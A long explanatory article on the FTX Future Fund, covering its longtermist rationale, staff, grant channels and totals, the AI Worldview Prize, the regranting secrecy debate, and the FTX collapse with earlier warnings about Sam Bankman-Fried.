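# The FTX Future Fund and its collapse

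## How the fund was set up and who ran it

The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaker that funded work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including research on making artificial intelligence safe. It opened on 28 February 2022 and closed a little over eight months later, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and the fund's staff resigned. Most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. AI safety was then a small field with few funders, and the fund was briefly one of the largest. In a progress report that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 76 grants and investments in AI, more than in any other area. The collapse left some university researchers without money the fund had promised them. Others tried to return their grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters story that the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) summarised.

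### The ideas behind it

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), a group of young Oxford philosophers formally launched it in 2011. One of its early recommendations was "earning to give", which means taking a very well-paid job and donating much of the pay. In 2012 one of those philosophers, Will MacAskill, suggested this to Bankman-Fried, then a third-year physics student at MIT, who accepted the idea at once. Bankman-Fried became a trader at the Wall Street firm Jane Street Capital. He left in 2017 because he thought he could earn more, and so give more, in cryptocurrency, and he founded the trading firm Alameda Research and then FTX.

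People who earn to give still have to decide what to fund. One answer comes from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, which makes preventing catastrophe very valuable. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defended the stronger view that effects in the far future are the most important thing about the choices people face today.

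Nick Beckstead, who became the fund's chief executive, had made a similar case in his philosophy dissertation at Rutgers University. The argument that Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, set out runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity, or whatever valuable successors it has, may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the future has an astronomically large expected value (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability).
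3. Some things people could do now would be expected to shift the path of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the future is worth that much and people can shift it that far, then what matters most for the world as a whole is doing what is best for the long-run path.
5. So that is what matters most.

Making the future one millionth better in expectation is enough to satisfy step 3. The reason is a principle Beckstead calls Period Independence, which divides history into long periods, values each one regardless of how the others go, and adds up the values. If humanity has a billion good years ahead, that is a million periods of a thousand years each, so an improvement of one millionth is worth as much as an entire good millennium. Likewise, a 1% risk of extinction reduces the expected value of the future by 1%.

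Critics can reject the argument for the far future's importance at several points, and Beckstead discussed the main ones with Muehlhauser (2013) in the interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. On a strict "person-affecting" view, creating happy people is not good in itself, so extinction is bad only for those already alive. Beckstead finds that very hard to accept. Others think extra flourishing counts for less once there has been a lot of it. Beckstead replies by imagining that scientists discover that a vast, happy civilisation flourished long ago in an unreachable part of the universe. If extra flourishing did count for less, this news would make it less urgent to defend Earth against asteroids, which seems absurd.

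He could not answer an objection about tiny probabilities. The simplest assumptions that support his thesis also imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He recommended that people keep using inconsistent principles "tastefully" until someone finds better ones. He wrote that he did not have great confidence in the thesis, but that it could well be true and deserved more credence than most thoughtful people gave it. The dissertation leaves aside whose duty it is to act on the argument, and how the far future weighs against justice or special obligations.

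### From the argument to a list of causes

The fund's areas of interest fit this framework closely, although the team did not present them as derived from it. Beckstead had thought reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently wrecking humanity's potential) was perhaps the most attractive way to shape the far future, because it works even for people who know very little about what that future will be like. The fund's interest in AI, biological risk and great power relations fits this idea. He had also argued for broader efforts, such as improving education, political systems and values, which might lead to many small, lasting and unpredictable improvements. The fund's interest in "epistemic institutions" (ways for society to find out what is true), "values and reflective processes" and "empowering exceptional people" seems to reflect this second idea.

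Economic growth fits less well because, in the dissertation's terms, it mostly moves the world faster along the path it is already on. When a reader of the launch announcement raised this, the FTX Future Fund (2022) replied that it had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biology, but that it also thought the growth ideas were good from a longtermist point of view. The team added that its members disagreed about the order of priority.

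The same argument counted against animal welfare work. Beckstead had concluded in 2013 that reducing suffering on factory farms does little to shape the far future, and so was much less important, relative to other things, than he had once believed. In 2022 the team said, in reply to a question, that it would fund animal work only if there was a good case that it was among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

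### The launch plan

In its announcement, the fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion that year. Both figures were statements of intent rather than money committed to recipients.

The team's main goal for the year was to run "bold and decisive tests" of funding methods that could grow very large. The first tests were decentralised, chiefly an open call for applications and a regranting programme. Another idea, recruiting founders directly for projects the team wanted to see, was at an early stage but might become the main focus. The team reasoned that it would learn more from large tests than from cautious ones. It could continue or expand a method that worked, and if a bold version failed, it would have strong grounds for trying something entirely different. It particularly wanted projects that might one day spend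 tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

One reader asked what the fund would add to Open Philanthropy, already the largest funder of longtermist work. The team answered that its work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and its worldview very similar, but it hoped its new methods would lead to projects that otherwise would not have happened. So the fund brought the field more money and a different way of finding grants, but its views on what was worth funding differed little from Open Philanthropy's.

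### Donors, foundation and paying entities

The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, which dates from February 2021 according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Bankman-Fried was the foundation's principal donor, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. At the time, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, Ellison was co-chief executive of Alameda, Wang was FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Singh was FTX's head of engineering. The foundation's other programmes were FTX Climate, which began in July 2021 and aimed to make the exchange carbon-neutral; a fellowship in the Bahamas; and FTX Community, which covered global poverty, animal welfare and outreach.

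Day to day, the fund's own team chose the staff-led grants, reviewed the open-call applications, and screened regrantors' recommendations before approving them. Much less is on record about who oversaw the team. Beckstead mentioned "board members" in a reply to an applicant but didn't name them. The launch announcement doesn't cover whether Bankman-Fried or the other donors had to approve grants or could block them, or whether grants above a certain size went to the board.

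The best evidence of the donors' involvement comes from *Going Infinite* (2023), the journalist Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried. Lewis describes two nights of meetings in a Bahamas penthouse in the autumn of 2022, where the four donors discussed pandemics, AI and where the money should go next with the fund's staff and MacAskill. This suggests that the donors helped set priorities, but it doesn't show that they approved individual grants. *How EA is portrayed in Going Infinite* also quotes Lewis's figures: $30 million given in 2021, a pace of $300 million for 2022, and $1 billion in 2023. The 2021 figure predates the fund, and the other two are projections that the collapse made obsolete.

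Lewis had extraordinary access to Bankman-Fried, but reviewers questioned how he used it. Fortune's *In Going Infinite, Michael Lewis had incredible access to Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) called the book essential reading but judged that Bankman-Fried had played Lewis. Ricki Heicklen, a former Jane Street trader who had worked at a nonprofit funded by the foundation, argued in Asterisk's *Michael Lewis's Blind Side* that Lewis kept giving Bankman-Fried the benefit of the doubt and took technical claims on trust. She also pointed to a selection effect, in that the book gives the most room to the people who talked most. Lewis is probably right about details such as who was in the penthouse, but his account of why they were there, including a "cool lust" for logic, is his own interpretation.

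Different bodies paid the grants. Beckstead told the applicant that the money might come from the nonprofit FTX Foundation Inc., from a board member's donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts), or from another source if the project was a for-profit investment. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *The FTX Foundation is a philanthropic collective* (2022) lists another nonprofit, FTX Philanthropy Inc., which collected gifts from FTX's users and employees. The relationship between the two nonprofits is unclear.

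Money also reached grantees by at least one other route, which the team did not mention in public. A grantee later reported receiving a transfer from North Dimension, an Alameda company whose bank account also took in FTX customers' deposits, and the FTX estate's investigators traced other grants to accounts of the same kind. There is still no documentation of how much of the fund's giving passed through a charity's own account, or of what the staff knew about where each payment came from. They may have believed, or been told by FTX's lawyers, that the accounts held only company profits.

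Some universities asked about the foundation's legal status early on, in the comments under the launch announcement. Staff at the University of California, Berkeley asked for its full name, address and charitable status in the Bahamas. Hagedorn, an operations manager in the Santa Cruz office that handles research sponsors, asked for proof that the foundation legally existed, and posted much the same request again months later. The Irvine campus could not confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity. Without proof of that status, the campus could not accept the fund's 10% cap on overheads and would have to charge its full federal rate.

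The FTX Future Fund was offering up to $1 billion, but it had not put its legal name and tax letter where a university grants office could find them. Universities ask any new sponsor for such details. In an exchange about these details, someone did post a street address in Berkeley. The fund had a team of four and had given applicants worldwide three weeks to apply. The exchange is decent evidence of thin administration, but weak evidence of anything worse.

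### The team

Four people ran the fund at its launch, and a fifth had joined by June.

**Nick Beckstead** had been involved in effective altruism since graduate school. He co-founded the first US chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and he pledged half of his after-tax income. He then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Open Philanthropy, where, according to the EA Forum, he oversaw much of the research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. He joined the FTX Foundation as chief executive in November 2021. He later co-founded the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety legislation.

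**Leopold Aschenbrenner** entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian four years later. *Announcing the Future Fund*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called him "a driving force" behind the fund. He later joined OpenAI, which dismissed him in 2024. He then published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays predicting very rapid AI progress, and started an investment firm of the same name.

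**Will MacAskill** was the best-known of the group. He had long-standing ties to the others and had read every chapter of Beckstead's dissertation in draft. He now works at Forethought, a research organisation. In its essay series *Better Futures*, he argues that making the future much better if humanity survives may be a larger and more neglected problem than ensuring survival, though probably harder to make progress on.

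**Ketan Ramakrishnan**, a philosopher and lawyer, later joined the faculty of Yale Law School, where his work includes the law of liability for AI.

**Avital Balwit** won a Rhodes Scholarship in 2020 and turned it down. She ran a congressional campaign before joining the fund, and afterwards went to the AI company Anthropic, where she became chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### What was not the Future Fund

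FTX money also went to many other places in these years, and people often group it all together. The Bahamas fellowships were the program most closely related to the fund, with the same parent organization and donor. The foundation announced them in October 2021, four months before the fund opened, to support people working on high-impact projects and, according to the EA Forum, to build an effective altruism community where FTX had its headquarters. The fellowships also helped create a place where money was easy to find. Heicklen recalls that in May 2022, the quickest way to get a good job in effective altruism seemed to include a visit to the Bahamas. She bought a ticket, and within two weeks of her trip she had a job at a new nonprofit funded by the foundation.

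Bankman-Fried channeled his political spending through other people. His brother Gabe headed Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that handled much of it. The most conspicuous spending supported Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist and pandemic specialist who ran for Congress in Oregon and lost the Democratic primary in May 2022. According to Lewis, Bankman-Fried also planned to give $15 million to $30 million to the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell for use against candidates aligned with Donald Trump. Singh and another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, later pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions.

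There are few documented links between the fund and Bankman-Fried's political spending. Balwit ran Flynn's campaign, but US law bars a campaign from coordinating with outside groups that spend on its behalf, so her job does not in itself connect the fund to Bankman-Fried's spending on the race. Pandemic prevention was a priority for both the fund and the political spending. The strongest link is their shared source of money. Lewis's rough tally of where FTX's money went includes $1 billion in loans to Bankman-Fried and $543 million to Singh, for both political and effective altruist giving. Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment in Anthropic was separate from both the political spending and the fund's portfolio.

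## How it gave away money between February and October 2022

The fund gave money through three channels: the open call, regranting and staff-led grants. The best evidence on how they worked is *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), which the staff published at the end of June. It gives figures for each channel and compares the results with what the staff had hoped for. By then, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, already more than the $100 million minimum it had planned for the whole year.

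| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | about $27 million | $390,000 | 20% |
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | $185,000 | 23% |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73 million | $2.9 million | 55% |

These sums are best read as commitments, since the staff didn't report how much recipients had received. The averages are also a poor guide to the typical grant. Of the 168 regrants, 110 were for less than $50,000, and the 11 largest accounted for $23 million of the $31 million.

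### The open call

The staff wanted people outside their own circle to propose new projects, so they published a list of ideas, kept the form short, advertised on Twitter and gave people three weeks to apply. More than 1,700 applications came in. First reviewers scored them out of ten, and 20% got a six or better. The fund backed 18% of that group, or roughly 60 applications, and turned down the other 280 or so, though reviewers had thought them worth fairly close consideration. Applications with lower scores were nearly always rejected, and made up only about nine of the 69 that succeeded. The staff decided most cases within about two weeks, but spent much of their time arguing over borderline ones.

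The Future Fund's team called the result of its call for applications "fine" and had no plans to repeat it soon. They had hoped to hear from technology founders who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but most of the promising applications came from people already in the field. They had asked for projects that could grow very large, but applicants instead requested very large sums up front, sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars. The process took twice as long as the team had hoped, and they thought their other work produced more than twice as much value per hour.

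One reader of the update, posting as Locke_USA, doubted that the test could support these conclusions, because someone with a full-time job and no contacts in effective altruism could hardly hear of the call, think of a project and write it up in three weeks. Another reader followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the deadline. The objection seems right. The staff learned that a three-week call reaches insiders, which is much narrower than the conclusion that open calls don't attract new founders.

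They were more negative about a competition for project ideas and three public forms, including one for recommending grants, because all of these produced less useful information than they had hoped. They discontinued the forms. Their own list of project ideas was more useful. For example, it strongly influenced Apollo Academic Surveys, which received $250,000 to collect academic experts' views and publish them for free.

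### Regranting

The Future Fund used regranting because it thought many people shared its staff's values and knew of projects the staff would never hear about. Each regrantor received a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars and looked for people and projects to recommend for grants. The staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community. Unless they found a problem, they approved the grant, usually within 72 hours, and arranged payment. The fund warned regrantors that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because it mainly wanted to fund new things. It paid regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants, and paid them extra if it later funded the same project itself.

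About 20 people began testing the regranting programme in late February. In April the staff expanded it to more than 100 regrantors and over 50 grant recommenders, who could propose grants but had no budget. The staff set aside more than $100 million for a trial lasting until October. By mid-June regrantors had used less than a third of the money. Over half of them had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

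The staff liked regranting best of the fund's grantmaking channels. They wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects, and they thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, on their own judgment. Speed sometimes mattered too. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended a grant for him to work on biosecurity. The staff approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose the grant over a law firm's offer.

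Regranting also took less than half as much of the team's time per dollar as the open call, but this excludes the hours of the regrantors, who did most of the searching and checking. The staff had partly randomised who got a budget and who could only recommend grants, which might have shown whether budgets led to better grants. They planned a systematic review once the trial ended in October, and FTX failed in November.

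### Staff-led grants

The fund's own team made only 25 grants, but they accounted for more than half the money. The largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which also makes grants, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. The Atlas Fellowship received $5 million for scholarships for promising high school students, and Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, received $2 million. The FTX estate later demanded repayment from Lightcone.

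The staff had expected these grants to be good, but thought other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway, and their experience confirmed this. So by their own account, the fund gave most of its money through the channel that least changed which projects got funding.

### Where the money went

| Area | Grants and investments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million |
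| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10 million |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8 million |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7 million |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3 million |
| Great power relations | 6 | $2 million |
| Research that can help the fund improve | 4 | $1 million |
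| Space governance | 7 | under $1 million |
| Other | 17 | $16 million |

AI received the most grants but only about 15% of the money. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, many for small sums to students or people changing careers, while the staff made only one. AI's share of the money was probably small because few AI safety organisations in 2022 could have made good use of many millions of dollars. The total also leaves out some indirect support, since the effective altruism grants paid for student groups and conferences where people came across AI safety.

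The largest AI grant the staff described was $5 million to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. The hope was that people could supervise such a system by checking the steps of its work, even if they could no longer judge the final answer. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for a group working on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. ML Safety Scholars received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks. AI Impacts received up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people.

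In biosecurity, the fund gave SecureBio $1.2 million for staff to work on screening orders for synthetic DNA, early warning of outbreaks and better protective equipment. The largest biosecurity payment described was a $10 million investment in HelixNano, which was developing a vaccine meant to work against all variants of Covid-19. The fund also invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, where users bet play money on future events, and gave $2 million to launch the Swift Centre, a team of professional forecasters.

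By 1 September the total had reached $160 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). Most of the increase probably came from the roughly $25 million of grants that the staff had said in June were likely to follow soon. The total does not show how much money was paid. Kahn found that the fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics on global problems, whose trustees turned the money down after checking the donor.

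### The AI Worldview Prize

On 23 September the Future Fund offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. The staff wanted to test prizes as a way of giving money, and they thought it quite possible that their whole interest in AI was "a misguided sideshow". They published three probabilities, all Beckstead's, and said how far an argument would have to move each one to win a prize.

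| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

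The fund defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would transform the world about as much as a program that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

Beckstead put the probability of AGI by 2043 at 20%, or odds of one to four. An entrant arguing that it would come sooner could earn $500,000 by raising his estimate to 45%, which would take evidence about 3.3 times as likely to appear if AGI were coming by then as if it weren't. Evidence 12 times as likely would raise his estimate to 75%, and anything stronger would earn $1.5 million. An entrant who raised it only to 30% would miss both prizes but could still win one of several smaller ones, which started at $15,000. A panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) could also recommend awards of $200,000 or more for entries they thought the fund had wrongly passed over.

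Readers objected that so much money shouldn't depend on one person's beliefs, and that three months was too short to work out a new argument. One suggested paying for every shift in belief in proportion to its size. Another replied that a shift a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much as one that reaches it, because it changes few decisions and improves each of them only slightly.

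The most detailed complaint questioned whether anyone could persuade the fund. Beckstead relied partly on reports from Open Philanthropy, which had published outside experts' reviews of them. One reviewer, the economist Dietrich Vollrath, put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". The reader who complained asked why a new essay would change anything if reviews like that had not. Defenders answered that the critics mostly attacked the reports' precision or appealed to intuition. That reply is fair, but entrants still had to guess which of Beckstead's assumptions they needed to attack.

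Nobody found out whether the prize would have worked. In November Beckstead added a note that the fund was now very unlikely to pay, and encouraged entrants to submit their work to a contest Open Philanthropy was planning. Open Philanthropy offered six prizes totalling $225,000 and accepted anything published since the day the original prize opened. It received 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to an essay arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly escape its training. The organiser later wrote that the winning entries hadn't changed the Open Philanthropy judges' views "a ton".

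Beckstead's timelines now look too long. His probability curve slopes down gently from 2022 to 2100, with about twice as much weight per year at the start as at the end. With a 60% total, that implies about 1% a year at first, and so about a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, though it also might not. Anyone who takes that seriously would put much more weight on the early years than Beckstead did. His 20% estimate for 2043 hasn't been proved wrong, since the economic transformation in his definition hasn't happened and 2043 is still 16 years away.

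### The argument over the funding boom

Before the fund opened, Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell controlled about 80% of effective altruist grants, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a forum post from that time. The blogger Scott Alexander had just run his own grants programme, and he recalls "a sudden influx of money" in a passage on the wiki page *FTX Future Fund*. Several people he had supported later got much bigger grants from the fund.

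Some of the worry was about how easy money affects people's motives. The fund's staff complained that many open-call applicants had forced their projects to fit its areas of interest. The fund also paid regrantors partly by volume, which gave them a reason to spend. Staff wanted effective altruists to propose less "meta" work, meaning work on the movement itself, although a quarter of the fund's money had gone to effective altruism as an area. They wrote that few regrants looked like poor value so far, but they were judging their own decisions within four months, before most projects had results.

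The boom coincided with a publicity campaign for longtermism. In August MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a popular book arguing for longtermism, and toured to promote it while still on the fund's team. The fund also put $900,000 toward a blog prize meant to encourage public discussion of effective altruism and longtermism. After the collapse Benjamin Soskis, who studies philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the New York Times that donors "gain legitimation from their status as philanthropists", and that people have a strong incentive to let donors make the decisions as long as they keep giving. Readers discussed the article in *NY Times on the FTX implosion's impact on EA*.

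The article also criticised the fund for giving its two largest listed grants to organisations with ties to its own staff. The two grants came to about $29 million, or 22% of the fund's commitments by June. Beckstead and MacAskill were advisers to Longview and trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded. MacAskill chaired the centre's British board and Beckstead its American one. The FTX Foundation's board, which sat above the staff, consisted of three of its donors, Ellison, Wang and Singh.

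One reader replied that donors often sit on the boards of charities they support, to make sure the money is well used. Another answered by quoting the rules of two large American foundations. The MacArthur Foundation usually allows a grant to a staff member's charity, provided that person stays out of the decision and someone disinterested makes it. The Gates Foundation considers an advisory role without a binding vote unlikely to create an actual conflict. By these standards the Longview grant looks fairly harmless. The grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism would have been acceptable if Beckstead and MacAskill had both stepped aside, but there is no public record that they did. The fund checked its regrantors' recommendations for conflicts of interest, and it should have been able to show that it had also checked its own.

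The fund's staff-led grants probably added to Open Philanthropy's work mainly by giving more money to familiar recipients. That money still mattered. When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy warned in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would have to raise its bar and fund a smaller percentage of longtermist projects. Regranting was more likely to have found projects that Open Philanthropy would have missed.

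### Secret regrantors and their successors

The fund never published a list of its regrantors. When a reader asked for one in July 2022, others defended the secrecy. Jeff Kaufman expected applicants to overwhelm anyone on the list, and Ryan Carey thought people would learn to game the system. A reader called Gavin thought regrantors would suspect everyone they met of wanting money. He admitted that secrecy carried risks such as nepotism, but thought them smaller. The open call had given people without connections another way to apply, but the fund had no plans to run it again soon.

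Manifund, a charity that also runs a regranting programme, names its regrantors and publishes their grants. In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Manifund's head, Austin Chen, says the Future Fund's approach directly inspired much of the charity's work. The post announces that Ellison, one of the Future Fund's former donors, now works at Manifund, where she had used the pseudonym "Carol" for the previous two months.

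The argument over secrecy resumed on 23 November 2026, when Young (2026) suggested in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that freewheeling regranting might be back. He asked what Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors can defer to expert evaluators, should do differently. He had heard of groups of friends performing for regrantors, and of at least one regrantor who chose recipients they found attractive. Both stories are second-hand and anonymous, but if the first is true, secrecy didn't prevent the behaviour it was meant to prevent, because people in a small community could guess who had money. Young wanted stronger reporting of conflicts of interest.

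Young asked which grants of 2022 had been the most harmful, but neither he nor Chen named one. Chen believed the worst mistakes that year were things people had failed to do rather than bad grants, and respected the reasons for secrecy but thought it "maybe didn't really work". Both had ties to the fund, which had provided seed money for Manifold Markets and whose staff had singled out a proposal from Young as one of the more interesting in the open call.

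## The resignation, the warnings and the inquiries

### The week FTX failed

FTX went from apparent health to bankruptcy in nine days. On 2 November 2022 a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Much of what Alameda owned was tokens tied to FTX, which would lose their value if FTX got into trouble. Customers started withdrawing their money, and on 8 November FTX stopped paying most of them. A rival exchange, Binance, agreed that day to buy FTX but backed out the next day. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and John Ray, a specialist in failed companies, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive.

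FTX couldn't pay all its customers back at once because Alameda had been using their deposits. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the appeals court judge Parker (2026) summarised the trial evidence on how this worked. Some of the money that customers thought they were sending to FTX went into Alameda's bank account instead. Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into FTX's code, which gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit. FTX had a legitimate reason to give Alameda some credit, since Alameda stood ready to buy and sell on the exchange so that customers could always trade. But Bankman-Fried had publicly promised that FTX would not use customers' money like this.

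The arrangement became dangerous when cryptocurrency prices fell. Alameda's net worth shrank from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders began recalling their loans. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money. At the end of June, the Future Fund's staff published their progress report.

### The resignation letter

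All five members of the team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, signed the letter. They wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses paying for the fund. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders "in the strongest possible terms", but did not yet say there had been any. They thought the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. They apologised to grantees and offered to help in a personal capacity, since they no longer worked for the fund.

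The five did not discuss what they had known about Bankman-Fried before that week. Readers immediately raised this in the comments under the letter.

### The split at Alameda in 2018

Nobody has produced evidence that the leaders of effective altruism knew about the fraud. There is much better evidence that several of them had heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty, most of which go back to April 2018, a year before FTX existed.

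Bankman-Fried had started Alameda the previous autumn with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two donors from the movement provided most of the early money. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, nearly all the early staff were effective altruists. Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer at Alameda, told the magazine that the firm didn't know how much money it had, and that Bankman-Fried treated its own capital and its trading capital as "all one pool".

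In early April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other executives confronted Bankman-Fried. Their planning document accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They offered to buy him out if he resigned, and threatened to leave if he didn't. He refused the next day. All four left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

Former staff disagree about parts of this. In a comment under the resignation letter, Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, summarized what friends at Alameda had told him. He wrote that Bankman-Fried had registered the firm in his own name, although the founders had agreed to share it, and had then used his legal ownership to deprive the others of their stakes. One person who had left in 2018 replied that the summary was inaccurate, especially on this last point, and that there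 was "no elaborate conspiracy". Bouscal thought the summary was overstated but basically right. As she understood it, Bankman-Fried had turned down the buyout and instead bought the others out, from a much stronger position than he should have had.

They also disagreed about what had been wrong with him. The other former employee stressed his appetite for risk and his rudeness. Bouscal said the real problem was that he disregarded legal safeguards and believed rules didn't apply to him. She added that her view of him had been among the most negative in the firm, and that people should discount her account for that reason.

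Vaughan made at least one error, claiming that most of those who left had signed non-disclosure agreements in return for severance pay, which would explain why the public had heard so little. Two people who left, one of whom had helped negotiate the terms, said their agreements contained no clause against criticising Bankman-Fried. Bouscal, one of Vaughan's sources for the claim, accepted that she had probably misremembered. So fear of Bankman-Fried, or of harming one's career in a small movement, explains most of the silence better than non-disclosure agreements do.

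### What the leaders heard

TIME reported that Mac Aulay and others complained about Bankman-Fried to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. Four people with knowledge of the conversations confirmed this. The complaints accused him of dishonesty and also covered his control of the company and his sexual relationships with subordinates. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019.

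There is less evidence about how MacAskill responded. Bouscal recalled that he "basically took Sam's side" in a phone call with Mac Aulay and "basically threatened" her. But Bouscal, a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, seems to have heard about the call from her just afterwards. Better evidence comes from an email written at the time, in which someone senior in the movement said they had raised worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness with MacAskill, who had dismissed them as "rumor". Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which may have made her warnings easier to dismiss. Bankman-Fried left the centre's board in 2019, and the centre did not answer the magazine's questions about why.

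MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an independent investigation that was under way. Karnofsky did not respond.

The warnings also spread unevenly. One commenter under the resignation letter had asked several leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and heard only that Alameda had been through a hard breakup and that those who left felt cheated. A commenter from Lightcone had heard from almost everyone they spoke to that they should assume Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people, but many of these people were visibly afraid of retribution and insisted on confidentiality. Lightcone took the fund's money anyway. The commenter reasoned that accepting money from people of bad character is fine because it leaves more of the better donors' money for other uses. In hindsight, the commenter thought the main damage was that people who took FTX's money became less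 willing to criticise FTX.

People who left Alameda in April 2018 could not have known about the misuse of FTX deposits, and none of them says they foresaw a fraud on that scale. But they complained about misreported numbers and pooled money as well as a difficult boss. Those financial problems were close to what later went wrong at FTX, and they were a good reason to ask for audited accounts before building a movement's budget around one man. A commenter who had known of Bankman-Fried's "bad character" asked what else they should have done. They had warned people privately, had no evidence to take to the authorities, and thought public accusations would border on slander.

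That is a reasonable defence of people who kept quiet in public, but it doesn't cover people who promoted Bankman-Fried. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

### MacAskill's explanations

The day after the resignation, MacAskill tweeted that if Bankman-Fried had lied and misused customers' funds, he had betrayed MacAskill as well as his customers, employees and investors. He didn't mention the earlier warnings. He then said little about the affair until April 2024, when he discussed it on two podcasts and in a long post on the EA Forum. He said he had not suspected fraud and had seen the 2018 split largely as a dispute between founders. He also doubted that Bankman-Fried had decided to steal by calculating that the good would outweigh the harm. Research on white-collar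 criminals suggests that they seldom make such careful calculations, and MacAskill thought arrogance and carelessness explained more of his conduct.

This may be correct, but MacAskill has an obvious interest in people believing it, since it takes some of the blame away from ideas he had taught Bankman-Fried.

### What Bankman-Fried said about ethics

Bankman-Fried gave mixed accounts of how sincere his stated ethics were. On 16 November 2022 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper published private messages in which he told her that his public support for regulation had been mostly public relations, and swore about regulators. He also disowned an earlier statement to her that people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good. When Piper asked whether the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", he answered yes, then added that this wasn't all of it, but a lot of it. Futurism later reported that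 he had admitted this, but the quoted words were Piper's.

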